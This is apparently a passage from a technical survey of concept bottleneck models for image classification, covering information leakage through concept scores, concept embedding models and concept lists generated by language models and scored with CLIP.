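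A rough calculation shows how well such a lookup would score. Suppose a model recognises the species as often as the ordinary network, 82.5% of the time, and copies the concept list of the species it predicts. It makes concept errors only in the other 17.5% of photographs. If a tenth of all labels are "present", two unrelated species disagree on about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them. The concept error is then 0.175 × 0.18, or about 3.2%, and probably less in practice, because models tend to confuse species that look alike. The three CBMs had concept errors of 3.1% to 3.4%, so concept accuracy on these labels cannot distinguish a model that detects the parts from one that infers them from the species.

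The labels also make interventions look more effective. The true values of the 112 concepts nearly identify the species, so a simulated user who corrects every concept nearly supplies the answer. Koh and colleagues limited this by setting the concepts of hidden parts to "absent", but they still describe their CUB results as optimistic.

### How researchers found the leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reduced the bottleneck to a single concept and trained a separate model for each of the ten X-ray concepts. One clinical sign gives limited information about the severity of arthritis, so a model that uses the sign's score as intended should do about as well as one that receives the true label. The table gives the range of errors.

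| Input to the label predictor | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM's scores | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM's scores | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM's scores | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept did nearly as well as one with all ten. The one-concept model's score must have carried information about severity that the concept label does not contain. The X-ray labels describe individual images, so this leakage does not depend on giving a whole species the same labels, as CUB does. Margeloiu and colleagues recommended independent training, whose results stayed close to those of the true labels. They also found that heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, even with independent training, though they warn that heatmap methods may not suit these models.

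Joint training directly encourages g to encode extra information about the class, whereas sequential training does not, because g is finished before f is trained. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also occurs with sequential training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a model with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are absent from every remaining image, so their true labels carry no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a second network predicted whether the digit was odd or even from the model's two concept probabilities with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

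The leaked information comes from how confidently the model rejects each concept. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the model might assign "is a 4" a probability of 0.05 for the 9 and 0.001 for the 0. Both values mean the concept is absent, but the difference between them contains information about the digit.

Another of their experiments left out a necessary concept. The data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the class was positive if at least two were present. A model given only two of them can determine the class when they agree but has to guess when they disagree. The two concepts disagree in both a random positive example and a random negative one a quarter of the time, and guessing puts half of these pairs in the wrong order. The best area under the ROC curve is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and an ordinary network given the two true concept labels reached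 exactly that. A joint CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its concept scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an area of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information.

Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed score to the model to represent the missing concept. The score did not reliably represent it, and the named scores still leaked information.

### A score of 0.7 or 0.9

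*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains leakage using cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A model can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. The label predictor can then identify the animal by comparing the two scores, although the concepts themselves do not distinguish cats from dogs.

A single concept score can leak information about the class. In an invented example, the only concept is "yellow belly", and the two classes are Wilson's warbler and the prothonotary warbler, which both have yellow bellies. A joint model could give both species a score of 0.9, or it could give Wilson's warbler 0.9 and the prothonotary warbler 0.7. If the scores differ, the linear layer can separate the species by setting the logit for Wilson's warbler minus the logit for the prothonotary warbler to 50s −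 40, where s is the concept score. This difference is +5 at 0.9 and −5 at 0.7, so the correct species gets a probability of 0.993 in both cases.

| Scores for the two species | Average concept loss | Class loss | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.799 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.231 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.238 |

Giving two yellow-bellied birds different scores for "yellow belly", such as 0.9 and 0.7, lowers the total training loss, even when the concept and class losses have equal weight. Concept accuracy does not reveal the problem, because both scores count as "present". The explanation shown to the user is also correct, though incomplete, because both birds have yellow bellies.

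An intervention exposes the leakage. If a birder looks at a prothonotary warbler, confirms that its belly is yellow and sets the score to 1, the lead becomes 50 × 1 − 40 = +10 and the model switches to Wilson's warbler. Entering a true fact about the bird has made a correct prediction wrong. The two species share the score and its name, but the label predictor treats 0.7 and 0.9 as separate concepts, one for each class.

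### Two kinds of leakage

Later papers define leakage through mutual information, written I(A; B), the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) describes two kinds of leakage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Let C be the true label of a concept, Ĉ the model's score or vector for it, and Y the class.

Task leakage: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

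Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ; C′) > I(C; C′), where C′ is the true label of another concept

In the warbler example, the true label is "present" for both species and does not distinguish them, so I(C; Y) = 0. The scores of 0.7 and 0.9 do identify the species, so I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 bit if the two are equally common. Because Wilson's warbler has a black crown and the prothonotary warbler does not, the "yellow belly" score also reveals the crown, which is one bit of inter-concept leakage. The two kinds of leakage are hard to separate when every photograph of a species has the same labels, because a score that identifies the species also identifies all its concepts.

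These inequalities can miss leakage when a score is inaccurate. A score that often gets the belly wrong loses legitimate information, and this loss can cancel out what the score reveals about the class by other means. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead uses I(Y; Ĉ | C), where C now stands for the yes-or-no concepts and Ĉ for their probabilities. This measures what the probabilities add about the class once the yes-or-no values are known, so a loss elsewhere cannot cancel it out. It also gives one bit for the warblers.

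### Yes-or-no concepts and side channels

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. Both warblers then get a 1, which matches their concept labels, and the predictor can no longer distinguish them. Havasi and colleagues call models that round the scores "hard CBMs" and models that pass on the probabilities "soft CBMs". Hard CBMs are usually less accurate, and Havasi and colleagues give two reasons for this.

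One is an incomplete concept list. If the photograph contains information about the species that no concept captures, a hard CBM cannot use it. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a few unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns for itself, and measure how much the named concepts cover:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

Here C is the full list of concepts and X is the image. A value of 1 means the concepts contain everything the image reveals about the class, and 0 means they contain nothing useful. The user can also make predictions without the side channel by averaging over the side-channel values that usually accompany the named concepts.

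The other reason is that a standard CBM predicts each concept separately. It may give both "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5, although no animal in the data has both. A soft label predictor can learn what this pair of numbers means, but a hard one may receive the impossible combination. Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts one after another, so that predicting "fur" lowers the probability of "scales".

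Rounding reduces leakage but does not rule it out. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a good deal of information about the digits. Eight such concepts have 256 combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that hard CBMs can leak information through irrelevant concepts.

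*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a direct test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The test retrains each model with shuffled concept labels, after which a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing. A hard CBM performed at or near chance, while a label-free CBM, whose concepts come from a language model, remained almost as accurate as with the true labels. When the models received all the true concept values, the hard CBM became more accurate and the label-free one much less accurate, as expected from the warbler example. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings as concepts.

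### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. For each concept, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' model computes a "present" vector c⁺ and an "absent" vector c⁻ from the image, then averages them, weighted by the predicted probability p that the concept is present. With 16 numbers per vector, the label predictor for CUB's 112 concepts receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

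The model learns concepts and classes jointly, with an added step called RandInt. For each concept, RandInt replaces p with the true concept label a quarter of the time during training. If the concept is present, the label predictor then receives only c⁺, so the class loss changes c⁺ but not c⁻. This prepares the model for users who correct its concept predictions.

The gains in accuracy were largest where the concepts did not determine the class. In one artificial task with two arrows, the concepts are whether each arrow points the same way as its own reference arrow, and the class is whether the two arrows point the same way as each other. Concept embedding models beat ordinary CBMs on this task by up to 45 percentage points. On a set of celebrity faces with six concepts and 256 classes, they were about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. Six yes-or-no concepts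 have only 64 combinations, too few to identify 256 classes, so the rest of the information must have come from variation within the concept vectors.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show some of that variation on CUB. The vectors for "has white wings" form two clear clusters, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Within each cluster, the vectors group by species, and the nearest neighbours of a bird's vector usually come from the same species. The researchers describe this as a meaningful hierarchy, and it also means that the label predictor can use the white-wings vector to identify the species, which is task leakage.

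They also trained a model on 28 of the CUB concepts, then used a linear probe to predict the other 84 from its vectors. The probe was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a model with the same number of values in its bottleneck but no separate vector for each concept. They take this as evidence that the separate vectors are more interpretable. But always answering "absent" would score about 90% if the 84 concepts are as rare as the full list. The probe's accuracy could also come from vectors that encode the species, since the species determines CUB's concept labels.

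Corrections worked well despite this, because setting p to 1 swaps one vector for another computed from the same image, which keeps the information about the species. The model also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary CBMs did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because even the wrong vector carries useful information about the class.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

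Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a score for containing all the information about its concept, but does not penalise it for containing other information. A score could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss, as long as the concept could be read from it.

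The minimal CBM adds a penalty for whatever the score reveals about the image beyond the concept, I(Ĉ; X | C). For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the unbounded score and a target of +3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 in the warbler example correspond to unbounded scores of 2.20 and 0.85, with squared distances of 0.64 and 4.63 from the target. Giving the two species different scores therefore incurs a penalty. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, which blurs any small differences that remain.

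To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images off the concept list and tested how much the scores revealed about them. They report the share of the uncertainty about an omitted property that disappears when the scores are added to the true concepts. The table shows this share beside accuracy, both in percent. In Shapes3D and MPI3D, the class is the shape of an object, and the omitted properties include the wall colour or the object's position. For CUB, they drew the concepts from 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes and omitted 15 other groups.

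| Model | Shapes3D: leaked | Accuracy | MPI3D: leaked | Accuracy | CUB: leaked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 | 100.0 | 35.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| CBM | 18.1 | 100.0 | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embedding model | 15.8 | 100.0 | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 2.5 | 100.0 | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0 | 30.1 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

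The results on the first two datasets support the argument. An ordinary CBM classified nearly every image correctly, although its concepts are poor evidence of the shape. Once the strong penalty restricted the scores to their concepts, accuracy fell to between 25% and 30%. The title somewhat overstates the case, because the CBM leaked less than the ordinary network on both datasets.

The evidence is weaker on CUB. The CBM and the ordinary network leaked equally little by this measure, and even the strong penalty lowered the figure by only 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 for each value. This is probably because 12 groups of attributes already identify most species. Since all photographs of a species have the same labels, the true concepts then also determine the omitted attributes, which leaves little uncertainty for the scores to remove.

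The measure can also miss task leakage, so a low value in this table does not prove that a bottleneck works. With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the scores revealed only 2.5% of the omitted properties, but the model still identified every shape. It must have passed on the shape itself, which is not one of the measured properties.

The argument also has less force for independent training. The concept scores may contain extra information, but the label predictor is trained only on true concepts, so it cannot learn to use that information. For joint training, which Almudévar and colleagues analyse, the missing penalty is a real flaw. Some of their ordinary CBMs made more errors after users corrected several concepts, while minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty generally gained most from corrections. On CUB, the weak penalty did not reduce accuracy.

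### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embedding models, replies that real concept lists are almost never complete. If the list omits scales, a model without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles. His 2026 paper therefore argues for controlling leakage instead of eliminating it, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: the model keeps the information about the class that the image contains and the concepts lack.
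- Localisation: the information about each named concept sits in a known component, which an intervention can change without destroying the rest.

One proposal adds a second class loss to training. The model replaces all its concept scores with the true concept labels, predicts the class again and is penalized for any mistakes. This trains the label predictor to use the named concepts correctly and to take any further information from elsewhere. Concept embedding models already do something similar through RandInt.

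The main test uses a deliberately incomplete version of CUB, with 22 concepts from 7 of the 28 groups. One model adds 500 unnamed values to the 22 concept scores. Trained with the extra loss, it reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independent CBM, and did better across the range of interventions. The two recognised the concepts about equally well, with average areas under the ROC curve of 0.937 and 0.939 respectively. Without the extra loss, the same kind of model barely responded to corrections. Leakage can therefore make interventions useless, but it does not always do so.

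The difference of 25.7 points is a strong argument when the concept list really is this short. It is a weaker argument when the list is complete, since Koh and colleagues' independent CBM was then only 6.5 points behind an ordinary network. The difference is also the part of the model's accuracy that the 22 concepts cannot explain. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would explain no more and be wrong more often.

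He also compares the five largest weights in each model's label predictor for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in the leaky model and the independent CBM, close to the 4.45 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01. The named concepts therefore kept their relative importance, but they may not decide the prediction, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. For example, five concepts with a weight of 2 can contribute at most 10 points to a class score, while 500 unnamed values of 1 with a weight of 0.1 would contribute 50.

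Those 500 values can also encode anything that predicts the species in the training images, including the background. Koh and colleagues' CBMs classified birds in new surroundings more accurately than an ordinary network did, and an open side channel could remove that advantage. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make interventions less effective when test images differ from training images, but he treats reliance on such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and does not address it. On a dataset of 717 scene types with about 20 images each, he had to switch off 75% of the unnamed values at random during training to prevent the model from using them to memorise the images.

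The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. As future work, Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a component for useful information that the concepts lack, so that each named score can reflect only its concept. Espinosa Zarlenga's model with 500 unnamed values has the same layout, but not their penalty on the named scores. Under either proposal, "yellow belly" could remain one concept for all species, while the details that distinguish the species go into a separate channel that the user knows about. The two sides still disagree about designs such as concept embedding models, which keep the extra information inside the concept vectors, so a user cannot tell how much of the evidence for a species comes from the belly.

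Neither set of CUB results establishes that the belly matters at all, because both papers judge concept predictions against the species-wide labels.

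## Concept lists written by language models, 2022 to 2026

Koh and colleagues' CBM for birds relied on CUB's attribute labels, but most datasets have no such labels. From 2022, researchers used a language model such as GPT-3 to write the list of concepts and CLIP to score how well each concept fits each image. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained on captioned images. Both encoders output vectors of the same length, and an image's vector lies close to that of its caption.

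The text encoder can turn any phrase into a concept vector. To score a photograph for "yellow belly", a program encodes the phrase and the photograph and takes the dot product of the two vectors, so nobody has to label images. The designer still has to decide whether each class has its own list of phrases or all classes share one.

### A list for each class

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, wrote a separate list for every class. Their model, LaBo, works as follows:

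1. Ask GPT-3 to describe the class, using five prompt templates, until there are 500 sentences. Split these into short phrases and delete the class name wherever it appears.
2. Select 50 phrases for the class with the formula below.
3. Score each image on every phrase by the dot product of their CLIP vectors.
4. Train a linear layer from these scores to the classes. At the start, each phrase has a higher weight for the class whose list it came from.

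The selection in step 2 looks for the list C that maximises

α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max cos(s, c)

The first sum runs over the phrases c in the list. The second runs over all candidate phrases s for the class and takes the cosine similarity between s and the closest phrase in the list, which rewards variety. α and β set the balance. D(c) measures how strongly a phrase points to particular classes:

D(c) = Σ p(y | c) · log p(y | c), summed over all classes y

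Here p(y | c) is the average dot product between the phrase and the images of class y, divided by the sum of these averages over all classes. D is 0 for a phrase that matches only one class, log(1/3) = −1.10 for a phrase that matches three classes equally well, and −2.30 for ten. The phrase "yellow belly" fits three of the four species in the earlier example, so it would score lower than an equally varied phrase that fits only the kingbird. The rule favours distinctive phrases much as ProtoPNet's separation cost favours distinctive prototypes.

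Each list is written for one class, but LaBo's linear layer has a weight for every pair of phrase and class, so a phrase from a warbler's list can also affect the kingbird's score. With 50 phrases for each of CUB's 200 species, the model uses 10,000 phrases and two million weights.

LaBo averaged 85.7% accuracy across 11 datasets when trained on all the images, compared with 87.4% for a linear probe on the same CLIP features. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% and the probe 51.7%. GPT-3's descriptions therefore helped most when there were few training images.

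Yang and colleagues also checked the phrases with Mechanical Turk workers. For each high-weight phrase, the workers marked which images it described among ten images of the class and among the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for the phrase. On average, they marked 24.0% of the class images and 14.1% of CLIP's top-ranked images. For phrases picked at random from the candidates, the figures were 22.8% and 22.5%, so selecting for distinctiveness made CLIP's rankings agree less with human judgement. Some phrases do not describe anything visible. One of the three highest-weighted phrases for the arctic tern lists the countries where it breeds, and one for the Barbeton daisy gives the origin of its name. If CLIP gives such a phrase a high score for the right photographs, it has probably recognised the bird or flower first.

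### One common list

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the phrases for all classes into one list. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Pool the answers.
2. Delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases whose text vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with a class name, and phrases that have one above 0.9 with another phrase on the list. Also delete phrases that match no training images well according to CLIP.
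3. Train a linear concept layer on the backbone's features so that its scores follow CLIP's. Drop the concepts for which this works badly.
4. Train a linear layer from concept scores to classes with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

Step 2 produces one list shared by all classes. If GPT-3 lists "yellow belly" for the kingbird and "bright yellow belly" for a warbler, the filter keeps only one of them, and both classes use it. The final list has 211 concepts for CUB, about a fiftieth as many as LaBo's, and 4,505 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

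Step 3 lets the model use a backbone other than CLIP. Let p be the list of CLIP's scores for one phrase on all training images, and q the concept layer's scores for the same phrase. The method rescales both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes every entry and takes the cosine similarity:

sim(q, p) = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Cubing gives the clearest examples the most weight in the similarity. An image two standard deviations above the mean counts as 8, and one that is half a standard deviation above it counts as 0.125. The method drops a concept if this similarity stays below 0.45 on validation images.

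Label-free CBM reached 74.3% accuracy on CUB, against 76.7% for its backbone without concepts. On ImageNet, where nobody had trained a CBM before, it reached 72.0%, against 76.1% without concepts. Experiments with meaningless phrases soon made these results weaker evidence that GPT-3 had listed the right concepts and that the model had learned them.

### Random words

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-3's phrases for CUB with phrases of one to five words picked at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the classifier was as accurate using random words as using GPT-3's descriptions. With 256 random phrases it was only slightly less accurate, and with 64 its accuracy dropped sharply.

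The reason is a matter of counting dimensions. Suppose a backbone describes each image with two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best way to recognise kingbirds is to compute 3z₁ + z₂. Let the "concept" vectors be "teapot" (1, 1) and "Tuesday" (1, −1). The concept scores are then z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, and

2 · teapot + 1 · Tuesday = 2(z₁ + z₂) + (z₁ − z₂) = 3z₁ + z₂

The linear layer has recovered the original classifier exactly. It can do this for any classifier, because two scores in different directions contain the same information as the two features. With the "teapot" score alone, it could only compute multiples of z₁ + z₂. Yan and colleagues' CLIP encoder outputs 512 numbers, and the vectors of random phrases point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the scores for 512 such phrases preserve almost all the information in an image.

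Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combine one to three colours with the word "wings". A long list of these phrases did worse than random words, because their meanings are related, so their vectors point in similar directions and miss much of what the features contain. A short list did better, because wing colour helps to identify a bird.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of the result. Suppose the features have d dimensions, the k concept vectors consist of random numbers from a normal distribution, and both the concept layer and the class layer are linear. The expected squared error in reproducing a classifier with weights w is then at most

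λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The limit falls in proportion to the number of concepts and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features. LaBo's 10,000 phrases for CUB are far beyond that point, since CLIP's image encoders output between 512 and 1,024 numbers. High accuracy with such a list says nothing about whether the phrases are appropriate, although they may be.

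### Counting the concepts that a class uses

To choose a short list of phrases, Yan and colleagues' own method, LM4CV, learns a small set of vectors that separate the classes, keeps them near CLIP's text vectors and replaces each with the closest phrase from GPT-3's list. With 32 phrases for all 200 species, it reached 60.3% on CUB, compared with 47.4% for a linear classifier that received the Mechanical Turk workers' labels for all 312 attributes.

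Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each class may use. Their number of effective concepts, or NEC, is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = number of nonzero weights in the class layer / number of classes

In the example with four birds and three concepts, every weight is nonzero, so the NEC is 3. PIP-Net, with about 1,075 nonzero weights for 200 species, has an NEC of about 5.4. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at an NEC of 5, since a user can inspect five concepts.

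Their own model, VLG-CBM, is also designed to improve the concept labels. A language model lists phrases for each class, and Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, looks for them in the training images. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence. This removes phrases that nothing in a picture can match, such as "loud music", which Srivastava and colleagues found in Label-free CBM's list. The table shows accuracy in percent at an NEC of 5. Two columns use CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, and the other uses a ResNet-18 pretrained on CUB.

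| Model | CUB, CLIP | CUB, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random concept vectors | 25.4 | 68.9 | 18.0 |
| LM4CV | 3.6 | – | 3.8 |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| LaBo | 42.0 | – | 24.3 |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4 | 75.8 | 59.7 |

With the CLIP encoder, the limit works as Srivastava and colleagues intended, and random vectors score far below VLG-CBM. With the ResNet-18, random vectors reach 68.9%, 15 points above Label-free CBM. This backbone has already learned to separate the 200 species, so even random directions in its features distinguish them well, and the sparse layer can use the best five of 512 for each species. A small NEC therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy reflects meaningful concepts.

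LM4CV's low scores have a different cause. Each of its classes uses every phrase, so an NEC of 5 limits it to five phrases in total, while the other models can use five different phrases for each species. NEC doesn't measure whether classes share concepts. It is 5 whether each of 200 species has five concepts of its own, 1,000 in total, or picks five from a common pool of 50.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the practice of explaining a prediction by its most important concepts. They kept only the five largest weights for each species in models trained without such a limit. This changed 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions on CUB, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's, so the top five concepts leave out much of what decides the class in these models.

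### Shuffled concept labels

The shuffled-label test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) leads to the same conclusion. For Label-free CBM, the test shuffles CLIP's scores among the training images, so the concept layer learns to match scores unrelated to the image. On CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1% accuracy, the model reached 65.3% with the shuffled scores and 64.8% with the correct ones.

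The theorem on random concepts suggests that this happens because the concept layer is large. The concept list for CIFAR-100 has 892 phrases, comparable to the number of features in a CLIP encoder. A layer of that size can pass on most of the features, regardless of what the layer has learned to compute.

However, the cut-off of 0.45 in step 3 of the complete method would have rejected all the shuffled concepts, so the test was possible only with this check switched off. A finished Label-free CBM contains concepts that agree with CLIP to some degree, but its accuracy doesn't depend on that agreement.

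The same weakness appears in a model with the proper labels, whose accuracy drops after its concept values are corrected. Label-free CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.7% to 77.8% when 50 of its 143 concepts were given their "true" values. These values also came from CLIP, so the result is about how the class layer uses the scores, not how well they match human judgement.

### Merging phrases across some classes

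LaBo's lists contain repeated concepts, while a common list includes concepts irrelevant to any given class. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PS-CBM, which gives each concept a class set, the classes it may describe.

The language model GPT-4o receives four varied photographs of each class and lists visual features in short phrases. Each phrase initially belongs to the classes for which GPT-4o listed it. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between every phrase and every training image. A filter keeps a phrase if its four highest similarities to images of its class average more than 0.20.

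Zhao and colleagues decide which phrases to merge by comparing their scores on images, as ProtoPShare does with prototypes. The similarity of two phrases is the cosine between their lists of scores on all training images. Suppose "yellow belly" scores 0.25, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.15 on four photographs, and "yellow underparts" scores 0.25, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.15. Their similarity is 0.9998. If "hooked beak" scores 0.16, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.24, its similarity to "yellow belly" is still 0.90, although its higher scores are on the other two photographs. All the scores are positive and lie in a narrow range, which pushes every cosine toward 1. Zhao and colleagues therefore merge two phrases only if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which they set for each dataset between 0.9996 and 0.9999.

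The merging itself is greedy. The procedure finds the phrase with the most near-duplicates, keeps it, deletes the duplicates and gives it all their classes. It then repeats this with the remaining phrases. An invented list for the four birds shows the effect:

| Phrase | Listed for | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | Tropical kingbird | Yellow underparts, bright yellow breast |
| Yellow underparts | Wilson's warbler | Yellow belly |
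| Bright yellow breast | Prothonotary warbler | Yellow belly |
| Hooked beak | Loggerhead shrike | Hooked bill |
| Hooked bill | Tropical kingbird | Hooked beak |

"Yellow belly" has two near-duplicates, so the procedure keeps it with a class set of three species. It then keeps one of the two beak phrases for the shrike and the kingbird. The order matters because "yellow underparts" and "bright yellow breast" are not near-duplicates of each other. If the procedure had started with "yellow underparts", it would have kept a separate phrase for the prothonotary warbler.

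A final rule limits each class to at most K exclusive concepts, meaning concepts assigned to that class alone. Zhao and colleagues tried values of K from 0 to 8. Accuracy rose sharply between 0 and 1 and levelled off after 2. Shared concepts alone were not enough to separate similar classes, but adding one or two exclusive concepts per class gave nearly all of the gain in accuracy. For CUB with the ResNet-50 encoder, they chose K = 1.

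They also built versions of the same system with independent lists, partly shared lists and one fully shared list. The partly shared version was the most accurate. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing than the user studies of prototypes did, because the language model, the backbone and the training procedure stay the same. It measures accuracy, so it doesn't show which version people understand best.

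Across 11 datasets with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, PS-CBM used far fewer concepts than LaBo or DN-CBM, which takes its concepts from a dictionary learned from CLIP's features. The table gives both the average accuracies that Zhao and colleagues state and the averages of their results for the individual datasets. The two differ, by more than two points for LaBo.

| Model | Concept lists | Average number of concepts | Stated average accuracy (%) | Average of the 11 results (%) |
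|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | One per class | 7,900 | 72.8 | 75.1 |
| VLG-CBM | One per class | 732 | 75.2 | 75.8 |
| Label-free CBM | Fully shared | 718 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| DN-CBM | Fully shared | 8,192 | 77.3 | 76.3 |
| PS-CBM | Partly shared | 545 | 78.3 | 78.4 |

PS-CBM leads in both columns. It leads LaBo by 5.5 points on the stated averages and 3.4 on the individual results, and DN-CBM by 1.0 and 2.1 respectively.

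### An efficiency score

To combine accuracy and the length of the list in one number, Zhao and colleagues define concept-efficient accuracy:

CEA = accuracy / (logₖ m)^0.25

Here m is the number of concepts, and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could give every class a different code, which is 8 for CUB's 200 species. LaBo reaches 66.8% on CUB with 10,000 concepts:

log₈ 10,000 = 4.43, and 4.43^0.25 = 1.45

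66.8 / 1.45 = 46.0

Zhao and colleagues give 46.1, presumably because they calculated it from an unrounded accuracy. PS-CBM scores 53.3 with an accuracy of 70.1%, which implies a list of about 500 concepts, or 2.5 per species.

The penalty for a long list is mild. If LaBo reached the same accuracy with 5,000 phrases, its score would rise by only 0.9 points. The exponent of 0.25 is a choice, and a larger one would favour short lists more strongly. Unlike the NEC, this measure rewards sharing because it counts the whole list, so a model with merged phrases has an advantage regardless of its accuracy.

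The formula's ideal is odd for an interpretable model. A classifier would get the best possible score on CUB by identifying every bird with eight concepts, but eight yes-or-no concepts can do that only as a code for the species. Arbitrary groupings of about 100 species each would have to replace concepts such as "yellow belly" and "hooked beak." Such codes are the kind of leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found with meaningless yes-or-no concepts.

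### What PS-CBM's labels contain

PS-CBM trains its concept layer on labels that mark a concept as present in an image if the image's class is in the concept's class set and CLIP's similarity exceeds 0.20. For example, the set for "yellow belly" might contain the kingbird and the two warblers but not the American goldfinch, because GPT-4o did not mention the belly when it described the goldfinch.

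| Photograph | CLIP similarity | Class in the set? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingbird, belly visible | 0.26 | Yes | Present |
| Kingbird, belly behind a branch | 0.17 | Yes | Absent |
| Goldfinch, yellow belly visible | 0.27 | No | Absent |
| Shrike, white belly | 0.15 | No | Absent |

The second row improves on the CUB labels of Koh and colleagues, which would mark the hidden belly as present. The label in the third row contradicts the photograph, and to reproduce it, the concept layer has to give a yellow belly a low score because the bird is a goldfinch. An exclusive concept is an extreme case, since its label can be "present" for only one class, and a model can mostly predict the label by recognising that class. The labels for VLG-CBM have the same flaw, because Srivastava and colleagues run the detector only on phrases from the list for the image's own class. Label-free CBM avoids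 it by comparing every image with every phrase.

The class sets apply only to these labels. Zhao and colleagues describe no restriction on the class layer, so a goldfinch's score can still depend on "yellow belly" even though the goldfinch is not in that concept's set.

Changing the threshold roughly shows how much the image-level part of the rule contributes. At 0.15, the average list has 548 concepts, almost the same as the 545 at 0.20, but accuracy is 76.1% instead of 78.4%. CLIP's similarities probably exceed the lower threshold in most images, which would make the labels nearly identical for all images of a class. If so, judging each image separately improves accuracy by about two percentage points.

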